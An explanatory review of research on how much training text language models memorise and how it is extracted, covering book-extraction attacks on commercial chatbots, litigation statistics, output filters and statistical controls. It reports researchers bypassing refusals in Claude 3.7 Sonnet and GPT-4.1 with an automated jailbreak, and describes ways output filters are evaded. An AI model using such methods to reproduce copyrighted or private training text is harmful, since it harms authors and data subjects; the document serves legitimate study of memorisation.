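The passages from ChatGPT were mostly short, and the researchers could not choose which ones they got. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover particular books in *Extracting books from production language models*. In August and September 2025, they tested Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3. They gave each model a few opening words from a book, usually from its first sentence, and kept asking for more if the model continued roughly correctly. They then measured how much of the book appeared in the output in long, nearly exact stretches.

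The best runs recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Gemini and Grok complied with the request, but Claude and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers had to use a known automated technique to get around their safeguards. *Explaining regurgitation* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Gemini run cost $2.44 and the Grok run $8.16, compared with $55 to $135 per book for Claude. The longest unbroken passage was 9,070 words, far more than the opening words could have supplied.

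Harry Potter was an extreme case. Ahmed and colleagues tried 11 books that were still in copyright, and most attempts recovered 10% or less. They recovered nearly all of two of those books from Claude, along with two older works in the public domain. They had picked mostly books that Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, was already known to have memorised heavily, so the sample was biased towards successful extraction.

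Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each product and do not claim to have extracted as much as possible from any of them. They say that their results support neither general claims about books nor a ranking of the four products by risk. A ranking would mislead because GPT-4.1, for example, refused to continue after the end of the first chapter. Its 4.0% figure reflects where it stopped, and its weights may hold much more. The differences between the products' results also cannot show whether sparse experts matter, because the products differ in training data, refusal training and filters as well.

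The researchers notified all four companies in September 2025. When they checked again in December, the procedure still worked on some of the systems.

### How often ordinary use yields training text

All of these results come from determined attempts to extract text. The most widely quoted estimate of how often users receive training text without such effort, 0.00012% of conversations, comes from one side of a lawsuit. The source is OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed on 4 September in the New York cases against it by the *New York Times* and other news publishers. OpenAI's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for passages from the publishers' articles and found 24 instances of verbatim reproduction, or about one per 833,000 conversations.

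The figure covers only the articles in the lawsuit, of which there are 10.8 million according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. A conversation that reproduced a software licence or a stranger's address would not count. The denominator includes every conversation, even those about recipes and spreadsheets, so the figure does not measure how often a request for an article yields its text. The longest passages that the experts identified ran to 29 and 43 words. Few if any would have met the 50-token minimum, about 38 words, in the study by Nasr and colleagues, and their 0.02% of tokens is not comparable with this 0.00012% of conversations.

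According to OpenAI, the publishers' own experts found rates between 0.000002% and 0.00011%. The headline figure is based on a count of 24, which has a 95% range of roughly 15 to 36, so chance is not a serious problem. It matters more whether the 20 million sampled conversations resemble the rest, and the publishers have challenged the figure on that ground.

In July, before the figure appeared, the publishers filed a motion for sanctions asking the judge to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample for any purpose (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They had requested 120 million conversations. They say that after the *Times* sued, OpenAI deleted billions of conversations and made tens of billions more unsearchable by compressing them. OpenAI also replaced over a million conversations in the chosen sample because it had since deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. Redactions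 hid some of the publishers' names and web domains, which made the remaining text harder to search.

Deletion could bias the count, because people who use ChatGPT to get around a paywall have a reason to erase the evidence. The judge raised this as a hypothetical, according to a proposed order in the Southern District of New York's *Daily News LP v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025). OpenAI calls the publishers' demands for conversations an invasion of its users' privacy in its running account of the case, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*.

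The publishers also argue that the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT fetched articles from the web. That may matter a great deal for their case but has little to do with memorisation. As Rijo points out, a passage copied from a fetched page looks just like one reproduced from the model's weights.

The bias would have to be very large for reproduction of memorised text to be common. If the true rate were ten times OpenAI's figure, reproduction would still occur in only one conversation in 83,000. At ChatGPT's scale, however, even OpenAI's own rate implies about 1,200 instances in every billion conversations.

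There is weak evidence that OpenAI's output filter does not explain the low rate. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the court ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million conversations from before it introduced the filter. The same court is hearing a parallel case over 212 books, in which OpenAI filed another brief titled *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). In that case, OpenAI's expert found 14 verbatim or near-verbatim instances in the 20 million conversations, a rate of 0.00007%. The plaintiffs' side found 31 in an overlapping set of 108 million, a rate of 0.00003%. If the extra 88 million are the older conversations, which seems likely because the counts match, reproduction of these books was no more common without the filter. The evidence is weak because the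 two sides may have searched in different ways.

The court had not yet ruled on the motion for sanctions when the parties filed their September briefs. PPC Land reports that the publishers therefore held back their claims about ChatGPT's outputs and pressed them only against Microsoft.

Both sides also ran deliberate extraction tests, though the public accounts so far come mainly from OpenAI. OpenAI's expert sent prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles and found no reproduction in more than 68,000 outputs. When the expert tried adversarial prompts on 19 articles, one from each news outlet, the models reproduced an average of 2.3% of the text. The publishers' experts sent over 250 million prompts, some to models that OpenAI has never released. They recovered text from fewer than 2.6% of the articles, and on average less than 4.4% of the text of those articles.

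OpenAI presents all these numbers as small, but the last two need careful interpretation. If the 250 million prompts were spread evenly over 10.8 million articles, each article got about 23, whereas OpenAI's expert used about 500 per article and recovered a larger share of the text. The additional prompts may account for much of that difference, although the two sides may also have counted matches differently. The 2.6% figure amounts to about 280,000 of the 10.8 million articles.

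The right measure of extraction depends on the harm in question. *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (Sag, 2026), a proposed brief supporting neither party, argues that courts deciding whether training is fair use should judge a model by its outputs under realistic conditions. That is reasonable if the concern is readers using ChatGPT in place of a newspaper, but it would be a poor test for private data, because someone trying to steal data has no reason to use the model as an ordinary user would.

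### What an output filter does

OpenAI lists four kinds of safeguard in its brief in the authors' case. It removes duplicates from the training data, chooses training settings that discourage memorisation, trains its models to refuse requests for copyrighted text, and filters outputs as the model generates them. Comparing every output with trillions of words of training data would be impractical, so the company uses a Bloom filter, a compact record of which items are on a list.

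To build one, a program runs each listed passage through several hash functions, which convert text into numbers, and switches on the bits at those positions in a long row of bits. It checks a new passage by computing its positions in the same way. If any of those bits is off, the passage is certainly not on the list. If all of them are on, it probably is, but other passages may have switched on the same bits by coincidence. For n listed passages, m bits and j hash functions, the chance of such a false alarm is about

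(1 − e^(−jn/m))^j

With ten bits per passage and seven hash functions, this comes to about 0.8%.

Gaps in the filter's list matter more for extraction than false alarms, which are a nuisance to users. OpenAI says it filled the filter with only a subset of its training data, chosen through internal tests for passages more prone to reproduction. News Plaintiffs describe the same process for *Times* articles and say OpenAI dropped text that fell below a set likelihood of reproduction. The filter therefore depends on how good those tests were. A test that prompted the finished chat model in the ordinary way could miss most of what the model had memorised, as ordinary prompting did with the passages from the divergence attack. A basic Bloom filter also recognises only exact matches, so near-verbatim copies can get past it.

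An employee, or someone who has stolen the weights, can run the model without the filter and see the output it would have blocked. Filtering also leaves open whether the weights themselves legally count as a copy. A filter can even reveal what it blocks, because a reply that stops partway through a passage suggests that the passage is on the filter's list. Nasr and colleagues concluded that a proper assessment of ChatGPT would also need access to the base model, which OpenAI had not released.

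## How much of 200 books Llama and other open models hold

Unlike OpenAI with ChatGPT, Meta and several other developers publish the weights of their base models. Anyone with enough hardware can therefore compute the probability that such a model gives to any passage, without refusals or an output filter. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) did this for 14 models and 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that several developers have used for training. Llama 3.1 70B held almost all of some novels but almost nothing of most other books.

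### Averages and single works

Most studies of memorisation report an average, the share of randomly chosen training passages that they can extract from a model. Cooper and colleagues began the same way, testing ten 100-token passages from each of 4,000 random books, and repeated this twice with other books. Among the 13 models in this test, Llama 3.1 70B had the highest rate, about 0.6%, and Phi 4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters, had the lowest, under 0.2%.

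An average rate of 0.6% could mean that the model holds 0.6% of every book, or that it holds one book in 167 in full and nothing of the rest, which for Books3 would be about 1,200 complete books. The average is also almost no help in judging how much of a particular book the model holds. A given book has about a 2% chance of being among the 4,000 sampled, and even if the model had memorised all of it, its ten passages would raise the average by only 0.025 percentage points.

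That matters a lot in copyright cases, which concern particular works. Defendants in these cases have used low averages to argue that memorisation is a rare bug. It may not matter to a developer comparing two training runs.

### Many attempts instead of one

The book study counts a passage as extracted if the model's probability of generating the true suffix is at least 0.1%, even if greedy decoding would not reproduce it. This is a form of the probabilistic test that Hayes and colleagues proposed. One draw misses a suffix of probability p with a chance of 1 − p, and n independent draws all miss it with a chance of (1 − p)ⁿ, so their formula for the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p, a 95% chance of success takes roughly 3/p draws, which is about 600 for p = 0.005 and about 3,000 for a passage right at the 0.1% threshold. To check the formula, Hayes and colleagues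 drew 1,000 continuations from Pythia 6.9B for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the observed frequencies matched the computed ones.

Greedy decoding misses many of these passages. Hayes and colleagues tested 10,000 emails from the Enron collection, which is part of the Pile. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of them from Pythia 2.8B and 3.07% from Pythia 12B. With top-k sampling (k = 40) and unlimited attempts, the rates were 9.04% and 16.07%. These higher rates are ceilings, not measures of how much text the models memorised, because they include every suffix in which each token ranks among the model's top 40 at its position, however improbable the whole suffix is. The model may have been able to predict some of those suffixes without memorising them.

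Greedy decoding can also rank two models in the wrong order. It extracted more from Pythia 1B than from GPT-Neo 1.3B, but when Hayes and colleagues allowed the same number of attempts on each model and required the same chance of success, GPT-Neo always had the higher extraction rate. Greedy decoding could misrank a sparse model and a dense one in the same way.

The greedy rate may overstate the risk for a user who makes few attempts. If a passage counts as extracted only when the user has at least a 99.9% chance of seeing it, the extraction rate for Pythia 2.8B reaches the greedy rate only at about 169 attempts per passage.

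Given enough attempts, a model will also produce text that was not in its training data. Hayes and colleagues used 10,000 emails from a spam-filtering benchmark as a control. They counted an email as extracted if the model had at least a 90% chance of producing it within 500,000 attempts. By this measure, 0.3% of the control emails were extracted, compared with 4.4% of the Enron emails. The control is only loosely matched, since mail collected for spam research may differ a good deal from office correspondence. The measure requires a probability of only about five in a million per attempt, and the 0.1% threshold in the book study is some 200 times stricter.

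### A window through every book

Cooper and colleagues slid a 100-token window through each book to find where the memorised text lies. They split each window into a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix and computed the suffix's probability under top-k sampling (k = 40, T = 1). Then they moved the window ten characters forward and repeated this to the end of the book. *The Great Gatsby*, at 270,870 characters, gives about 27,000 windows. They overlapped the windows heavily because outsiders rarely know where a developer cut a book into training sequences, and a window that starts in the wrong place may miss memorised text.

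Each window takes only a single pass through the model, but the main experiments still took 394 days of processor time.

The result for each book is its coverage:

coverage = characters inside at least one suffix with probability ≥ 0.1% / all characters in the book

To pass the threshold, a model must give the true tokens a geometric mean probability of about 87%. Fifty tokens of prose are about 150 to 200 characters long, so 15 to 20 suffixes span each character. Coverage counts a character if any one of those suffixes passes, which is generous, though the short prompts also make the measure strict.

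To check whether the test also flags text the models never saw, Cooper and colleagues ran the Llama models on four books published in 2025, after Meta had finished collecting training data for Llama 3.1. One was Emily Henry's novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*. Apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, the most likely suffix in about 62,000 windows had a probability of roughly one in ten quadrillion, far below the threshold of one in a thousand. A passage that clears the threshold is therefore very likely memorised, and the threshold could probably be much lower. Later work has calibrated the threshold for Llama 3.1 70B.

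The other control was Phi 4, which Microsoft says it did not train on whole copyrighted books. In *We Were Eight Years in Power*, a book of essays by Ta-Nehisi Coates, Phi 4 passed the threshold in only four small areas. These were famous quotations, including verses from the King James Bible and a line from a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. So a model can memorise a passage that appears in a book without training on the book, if the passage also appears elsewhere. The seven largest models in the study all memorised the same two parts of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, and both contain lines that many websites quote.

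The researchers drew half of the 200 books at random and chose the rest, which include a few academic titles and works by authors who were suing Meta. They added more bestsellers after noticing how much Llama 3.1 70B had memorised of the popular books. The sample is therefore useful for showing how much memorisation varies between books, but it isn't suited to estimating how many of the books in Books3 a model holds.

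### What the models held

The table shows coverage, in per cent, for nine of the books in seven of the models.

| Book | Pythia 12B | Phi 4 (14B) | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 1 65B | Llama 3.1 70B | DeepSeek v1 67B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 34.8 | 96.3 | 12.0 | 58.2 |
| *On Liberty* | 2.4 | 7.9 | 23.1 | 73.1 | 90.8 | 9.5 | 80.5 |
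| *Pride and Prejudice* | 0.9 | 5.6 | 56.9 | 72.6 | 84.2 | 33.4 | 27.3 |
| *Nineteen Eighty-Four* | 1.9 | 5.1 | 16.2 | 67.3 | 81.2 | 12.5 | 30.6 |
| *The Alchemist* | 0.7 | 1.0 | 2.9 | 11.9 | 49.1 | 3.9 | 5.8 |
| *A Game of Thrones* | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 3.3 | 39.4 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| *Beloved* | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 12.5 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| *Sandman Slim* | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| *The Art of Bonsai* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

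Most of the 200 books have low coverage, like those in the last two rows. Even in Llama 3.1 70B, which has the highest coverage overall, most are under 2%, and for many of these the extractable text is little more than the copyright notice. *The Art of Bonsai* and at least three other books have no coverage in any of the 14 models. The 81.2% figure for *Nineteen Eighty-Four* understates how much of the novel Llama 3.1 70B has memorised, because the Books3 file includes an editor's foreword and an appendix that the model has not memorised. High-probability passages run through the whole novel.

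The heavily memorised books are mostly famous, probably because a well-known novel is likely to appear in the training data several times, through other editions and long quotations. Two of the randomly drawn books, *The Alchemist* and *Slaughterhouse-Five* (29.6%), also had high coverage in Llama 3.1 70B, and both are international bestsellers.

Within a model family, larger models tend to hold more of a book. Llama 3.1 8B covers 2.6% of the first Harry Potter book, while Llama 3.1 70B covers 96.3%. Across families, size is a poor guide to how much of a given book a model holds. Llama 3.1 8B covers more than half of *Pride and Prejudice*, much more than models from DeepSeek and Alibaba that are eight or nine times larger.

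Newer Llama models also tend to hold more of these books than older ones of similar size. Coverage of the same Harry Potter book is 34.8% in Llama 1 65B, 36.4% in Llama 2 70B and 93.7% in Llama 3 70B, although Meta trained all three on Books3. The cause is unclear, but for Llama 3 Meta also took books from LibGen, another pirate library, which may have added more copies of popular titles.

All 14 models are dense, including the 67-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek, which later became known for sparse models. The study therefore gives no direct evidence about sparse experts, but it does show how much dense models of about the same size can differ for reasons other than sparsity. Among the four largest models in the table, coverage of *On Liberty* runs from 9.5% to 90.8%. If a sparse model from one developer held a tenth as much of some book as a dense model from another, that difference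 would be within the ordinary range.

Low coverage can understate how much of a book a model has memorised. Lengthening the prefixes from 50 tokens to 800 raised coverage of *Beloved* in Llama 3.1 70B from about 12.5% to nearly 80%. The same model memorised most of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, but some long stretches stayed below the extraction threshold at every prefix length.

Models also reproduce some passages more reliably than others. Suffixes that Llama 3.1 70B generates with a probability of at least 1% cover 90.9% of the first Harry Potter book, and those with a probability of at least 50% cover 43.3%. For Llama 1 65B, the corresponding figures are 25.5% and 4.4%.

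### A novel from six tokens

The window test is impractical for pirating a book because its prompts require half the text. To see whether a model could produce a long work by itself, Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B a six-token prompt consisting of a start-of-text marker and "Mr. and Mrs. D", from the first line of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

They used beam search, a decoding method that keeps several partial continuations at once, in this case eight, and discards the less probable ones after each new token. The model wrote 50 tokens at a time, each time continuing from its own output. Once the context reached 3,000 tokens, the program dropped the oldest text, so from then on the model worked only from what it had written.

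The output was a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match. Most of the differences were in spacing, capitals and the marking of italics, though the model occasionally skipped a one-line paragraph. The model tended to stop at the end of a chapter, so the researchers replaced its end-of-text marker with the heading of the next chapter. They also tried a handful of settings first. These steps could not have supplied the text of the novel, but they mean the experiment shows only that such extraction is possible, and the researchers call the book an extreme case. Ahmed and colleagues later recovered almost all of the same book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

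### Copies with small changes

The coverage figures count only exact copies. If a model is certain to reproduce a paragraph with one comma missing, the window test records nothing, although a novelist or the owner of a leaked address would hardly care about the comma. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, extend the probabilistic test to such cases. They measure the distance between two texts by the number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other, and define

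near-verbatim probability = sum of P(v | prefix) over every continuation v within the permitted distance

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues illustrate the method with a sentence about careless people from *The Great Gatsby*, on their web page *How much more extraction risk do we find when we count near-verbatim*. Llama 1 13B gives the exact continuation a probability of 0.143. A version that ends in an ellipsis instead of a full stop has a probability of 0.148, and one with two edits has 0.067. Together they add up to 0.358, two and a half times the probability of the exact continuation alone. Greedy decoding picks the version with the ellipsis, so the usual exact-match test would record a failure.

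There are too many acceptable versions of a suffix to add up all their probabilities. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a 50-token suffix, there is one exact copy, 50 × 31,999 versions with one token replaced, and 1,225 × 31,999² (more than a trillion) with two replaced. Each would need its own pass through the model, and almost all have a negligible probability.

One could instead draw random continuations and count those that come close enough, but this also takes a lot of compute. By the same formula as before, a near-verbatim probability of 1% takes about 300 draws for a 95% chance of at least one hit. Measuring a probability of 0.1% reliably takes about 100,000 draws for each passage, which would yield around 100 hits and still leave a standard error of about 10% of the estimate.

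The new method uses beam search because it finds probable continuations, and the few that matter are probable. It keeps 20 partial continuations and uses top-k sampling with k = 40.

1. Extend each partial continuation by each of its 40 most probable next tokens, which gives up to 800 candidates.
2. Multiply the probabilities along each candidate, and keep the 20 most probable.
3. Repeat until the last token of the suffix, then keep all 800 candidates.
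4. Add up the probabilities of those within the permitted distance of the true suffix.

The sum of the candidates' probabilities is a guaranteed lower bound on the true total, because the candidates are all different, each probability is exact, and anything the search discarded could only have raised the sum. Computing it takes about as much computation as 20 random draws. For one passage from *The Great Gatsby* with Llama 2 7B, allowing five edits, the bound was about 0.01, or 89% of an estimate based on 10,000 draws, while 20 random draws would most likely have found nothing.

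The search can also stop early if the best partial continuation drops below 0.1% divided by 800. Probabilities only fall as a continuation grows, and there can be at most 800 final candidates, so the total can then no longer reach the threshold. The model may have memorised a passage even when the bound is low, because a passage that begins with an unlikely word may fall out of the top 20 before its probable part begins.

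Near-verbatim copies add considerable risk. For OLMo 2 32B, a dense model from the Allen Institute for AI, the share of Wikipedia passages that pass the 0.1% threshold rises from 1.42% for exact copies to 2.57% for near-verbatim ones, an increase of about 80%. Some passages go from an exact probability of zero to a near-verbatim probability above 0.85. Top-k sampling never produces a token outside the 40 most likely, so a single misprint in the source could reduce the exact probability to zero if the model corrects it.

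A 0.1% probability of reproducing a passage exactly suggests that extraction would take about a thousand attempts, but Cooper and colleagues report that a single run of beam search often produces a near-verbatim copy of such passages. However, a model that hasn't memorised a passage can also predict a near-verbatim copy more easily than an exact one. The controls in the book study support the 0.1% threshold for exact copies, so near-verbatim rates need separate controls.

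### Whether the weights are a copy

If Llama 3.1 70B can write out a novel from a six-token prompt, its weights arguably contain the novel, since the prompt did not supply the text. This fits Cooper and Grimmelmann's view that a model that has memorised a work is a copy of it.

Courts may not go that far. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, point out that copyright law has never had to decide whether something that might or might not produce a work counts as a copy of it. They find little help in the American statute or the case law, and predict that US courts will apply a functional test, under which a model contains a copy of a work only if it is straightforward to extract that work. They consider this unsatisfying as policy but the most likely outcome under current law. (Lemley has represented defendants in some of the cases they discuss, including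 Meta, Anthropic and Stability AI. Cooper is the same Cooper in both papers, which differ less than they seem to, since one is about what a copy is and the other mostly about what judges will do.)

Judging by the book study, the first Harry Potter book in Llama 3.1 70B would surely meet the functional test, and *Sandman Slim* would not. *Beloved* is harder to judge because most of its text is extractable, but a user may have to type in 800 tokens to get 50, and someone who can do that already owns the book.

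The test would also make a model's legal status depend on which attacks have been published. Extracting training text from ChatGPT was not straightforward until Nasr and colleagues found their divergence attack. It then became straightforward for a time, although the discovery had not changed the model's weights.

Lemley and Cooper report that two European courts ruled on the question in November 2025 and reached opposite results. In a case between the music-rights society GEMA and OpenAI, the Munich Regional Court I found that ChatGPT incorporated a copy of copyrighted song lyrics. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the English High Court held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of Getty's pictures. The rulings concern different kinds of model and different national laws, so they don't directly contradict each other. The Munich result would also fit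 a functional test, because the lyrics had appeared in ChatGPT's outputs.

American courts have not yet decided whether a model that contains a particular book is a derivative work of it. They have rejected the broader claim that a model is a derivative work of everything in its training data. The window test can support the much narrower claim that a particular model contains a particular book. Cooper and colleagues think Llama 3.1 70B may be a derivative work of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, though fair use could still protect it.

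Developers who publish their weights face the greatest legal risk, because every download might distribute a copy of a memorised book. Cooper and colleagues conservatively guess that Llama 3.1 70B has been downloaded one million times, which would mean a million potentially infringing copies of each book it has substantially memorised. American law allows damages of up to $150,000 per infringed work, and a court can order the destruction of infringing copies.

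The differences between books also make it hard for authors to sue as a group, since members of a class must share common legal and factual issues. Even books by the same author can differ widely in how much of them models memorise. Long enough prompts extract most of Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* from Llama 3.1 70B, but the standard test found none of his memoir *The Beautiful Struggle* in any of the 14 models.

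## Telling memorised text from predictable text in OLMo 2

Extraction tests rely on the inference that a model has memorised any training passage it reproduces. Two papers from 2025 dispute this, because models can also reproduce text they never trained on. In an extreme example, Cooper and colleagues gave the chat version of OLMo 2 32B a passage and asked it to repeat it word for word. The model succeeded on 70.1% of 3,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data, and on 70.6% of 3,000 passages that appeared after its training data ended. Anyone who saw only the first figure could report a very high extraction rate, although the model was just copying its prompt.

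A published method has a similar flaw. It searches for a prompt, usually gibberish, that makes a model output a target sentence, and counts the sentence as memorised if the prompt is shorter than the sentence. Cooper and colleagues ran a slightly relaxed version on Llama 2 13B. They found a 14-token prompt for a famous 17-token remark by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, and a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training data ended. The second prompt contained some of the remark's own words.

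### Completing text after its removal

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could still complete text after it was deleted from the training data. Their main model had 1.6 billion parameters and was trained from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. Given the first 25 tokens of each document, it produced the next 25 exactly in 151,598 cases. The researchers deleted every exact copy of these 50-token sequences and trained a new model on the remaining data, but it still completed about 40% of them.

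Most of that 40% can be explained by near-copies that stayed in the training data after the exact text was deleted. Liu and colleagues picked a few of the surviving sequences at random and found close variants of every one in the training data. Their examples include a citation format from a study-guide website and a genealogy page that changes little except the surname. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeated the experiment on OLMo 2 1B, reports that licences and other boilerplate were especially common among the memorised sequences. When Liu and colleagues deleted any stretch that shared even five consecutive tokens with a target sequence, the share fell to about 1%, though this also removed 31% of the training data. Many of the remaining completions were simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals.

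In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that a correct completion does not by itself distinguish memory from skill, since a model that can add will complete a sum it has never seen. They trained small models on deduplicated 64-token web passages and prompted them with the first 32 tokens of each. The models completed every passage when the training set was very small. As the set grew, the completion rate fell until it almost equalled the rate on 10,000 passages the models had not seen. They conclude that with a large enough deduplicated dataset, all successful extraction is due to generalisation.

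That is a fair reading of their experiment, but removing duplicates also removed the main known cause of memorisation. Equal averages also do not rule out memorisation of a few unusual passages. In another of their runs, a 20-million-parameter model trained mostly on English text reproduced a whole Japanese passage from a single token.

Cooper and colleagues reply that a near-duplicate of training text should count as training text, so completing one is memorisation. This argument accounts for most of the 40%. It is less convincing against Morris and colleagues, who took some care over duplicates, although near-duplicates may have remained. In any case, Morris and colleagues had already made the kind of comparison Cooper and colleagues recommend, scoring similar unseen text in the same way to see whether the training text scores higher.

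Counting near-duplicates can miss text that a model learned from its training data. Liu and colleagues took recent texts of about 250 tokens and fine-tuned models on up to 2,000 corrupted copies of each. A model with 0.5 billion parameters learned to complete one of the texts verbatim even when about half the tokens in every copy had been replaced at random. No single copy was close to the original, so a search for near-duplicates could miss them all.

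### Setting a threshold from matched controls

Cooper and colleagues divide any extraction procedure into five parts:

1. a model;
2. a decoding rule, such as greedy decoding;
3. a rule for choosing the prompts;
4. a score for each candidate passage;
5. a rule that decides whether the score is high enough to call the passage memorised.

In discoverable extraction, for example, the score is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. In probabilistic extraction, it is the generation probability. Earlier studies often set the fifth part by convention, sometimes with an informal check on unseen text, whereas Cooper and colleagues calculate it from matched controls.

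A control must be absent from the training data, even as a near-duplicate, and researchers must select it the same way they selected the candidates, with the same source, format and length. Every control then goes through the same procedure as the candidates. If that procedure inflates scores for a reason unrelated to training, as asking the model to repeat a passage does, it also raises the controls' scores, and therefore the threshold.

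The comparison gives each candidate a conformal p-value. With N controls,

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the candidate) / (N + 1)

A small p-value means very few controls did as well as the candidate. The tester chooses a target false-positive rate in advance and calls the candidate memorised if p is no higher than that rate.

Suppose there are 999 controls and the target is 1%. If nine controls score at least as high as the candidate, p is 10/1,000, or 1%, and the candidate passes. With ten, p is 1.1% and it fails. The threshold is therefore the tenth-highest control score, which the candidate must exceed because a tie counts as a failure. The smallest possible p-value is 1/1,000, so 999 controls cannot support a claim at a rate below 0.1%.

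The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that if the candidate were also unseen text, it would be statistically no different from another control. It would then be equally likely to hold any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so its chance of landing in the top ten would be 1%. This is true whatever the shape of the score distribution, even if a few controls are far more predictable than the rest.

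### Where the guarantee stops

The 1% false-positive rate is an average over all the sets of controls the tester might have drawn. Any one set may give a threshold slightly too low or too high. With 999 independently drawn controls and few tied scores, the true rate lies between about 0.5% and 1.7% for 95% of possible sets.

The guarantee also doesn't limit how much memorisation the test misses. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) show how much a strict test can miss, although they tested membership inference rather than extraction. They repeated the last stage of OLMo 2 1B's pretraining with a few thousand documents inserted, and compared the result with the original model, which was not trained on them. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the comparison identified only 3.8% of the documents inserted once. It took between four and eight exposures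 to identify most of the scientific papers.

Poor matching is a more serious problem because it can produce false claims. If the controls are harder to predict than the candidates for reasons unrelated to training, the threshold will be too low. Researchers often use publication dates to find unseen text, but topics and style change over time. Banaei and colleagues cite earlier work in which simple classifiers that did not use the model outperformed published membership tests on several benchmarks.

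Banaei and colleagues avoided this by pairing documents of similar source, length and difficulty, then inserting one document, chosen at random, from each of the 7,814 pairs. Scientific papers that they never inserted still became about 4.3% more probable per token, apparently because the model had trained on related papers. Inserted papers gained only about 2.3% more than their partners. Without matched controls, the researchers could have mistaken the general rise for evidence that a paper was in the training data.

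Sometimes no good matching control text exists. There are no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle, for example, so a tester must use other detective fiction and report the substitution. Training text accidentally included among the controls has the opposite effect from poor matching. It tends to score high and raise the threshold, which makes the test miss more memorised text but does not produce false claims.

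Finally, the guarantee applies to one candidate at a time. A tester who runs 1,000 unseen texts through a 1% test should expect about ten false claims. The simplest correction divides the permitted error among all the tests, but keeping the chance of even one false claim below 5% across 5,000 candidates would then take 99,999 controls. Another established method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, instead limits the expected share of claims that are false. Cooper and colleagues think it would suit lists of texts whose membership in the training data is unknown, but they have not tried it.

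### Ten tokens against fifty

OLMo 2's training data is public, so Cooper and colleagues could check their method on text they knew was or wasn't in it. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages dated from January 2021 to December 2023, when the training data ends, and 5,000 controls from entries dated 2024. They prompted the base version of OLMo 2 32B with the 50 tokens before each suffix.

| | 10-token suffixes | 50-token suffixes |
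|---|---|---|
| Training passages reproduced by greedy decoding | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| False-positive rate, from the controls | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Probability threshold for a 0.1% false-positive rate | 0.95 | 0.0000089 |
| Training passages above that threshold, minus the false-positive rate | 1.06% | 2.64% |

With 10-token suffixes, the model reproduced 91 of the 5,000 controls. This false-positive rate of 1.82% is about 24% of the 7.54% rate for training text. (The table has 1.84% because the conformal formula adds one to both counts.) A study of training text alone would have attributed the whole 7.54% to memorisation, although ordinary predictability could explain about a quarter of it. We cannot tell from the controls which of the reproduced training passages the model only predicted.

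With 50-token suffixes, the model reproduced only one control, which turned out to contain text from before the cutoff. The usual 50-token minimum therefore looks sound for this model and this kind of text.

The lower half of the table uses generation probabilities under top-k sampling (k = 40) instead of greedy decoding. Ten tokens of unseen text are often so predictable that a training passage needs a probability above 95% to be distinguishable from unseen text. For a 50-token suffix, a probability of about one in 110,000 is enough. Longer suffixes therefore reveal more memorisation at the same false-positive rate, even though the model reproduces fewer of them outright.

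The 2.64% is probably too low. Cooper and colleagues found that 12 of the 5,000 controls contained older text, and 10 of those were among the highest scorers. They kept these controls in the main results to show their effect. At the strictest level that 5,000 controls allow, about 0.02%, removing them raised the measured rate from 0.44% to 3.06%.

The difference in dates could bias the results the other way. If entries from 2024 are harder to predict because they cover newer subjects, the false-positive rate for older entries would be higher than 1.84%. Random assignment, as Banaei and colleagues used, would settle this, but it requires control over training. For 50-token suffixes, the gap is probably too wide for the difference in dates to explain.

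Controls also make comparisons between models of different sizes fairer, because larger models are better at predicting unseen text too. In a further test, Cooper and colleagues sampled from the full distribution and gave each model its own threshold. At a target false-positive rate of 0.1%, the measured rates were 2.74% for OLMo 2 7B, 3.68% for 13B and 3.70% for 32B, so the two larger models were indistinguishable. At a target of 10%, the rates were 15.8%, 19.8% and 23.2%. The apparent effect of size depends on how strict the test is, and strictness would matter just as much in comparing a sparse model with a dense one.

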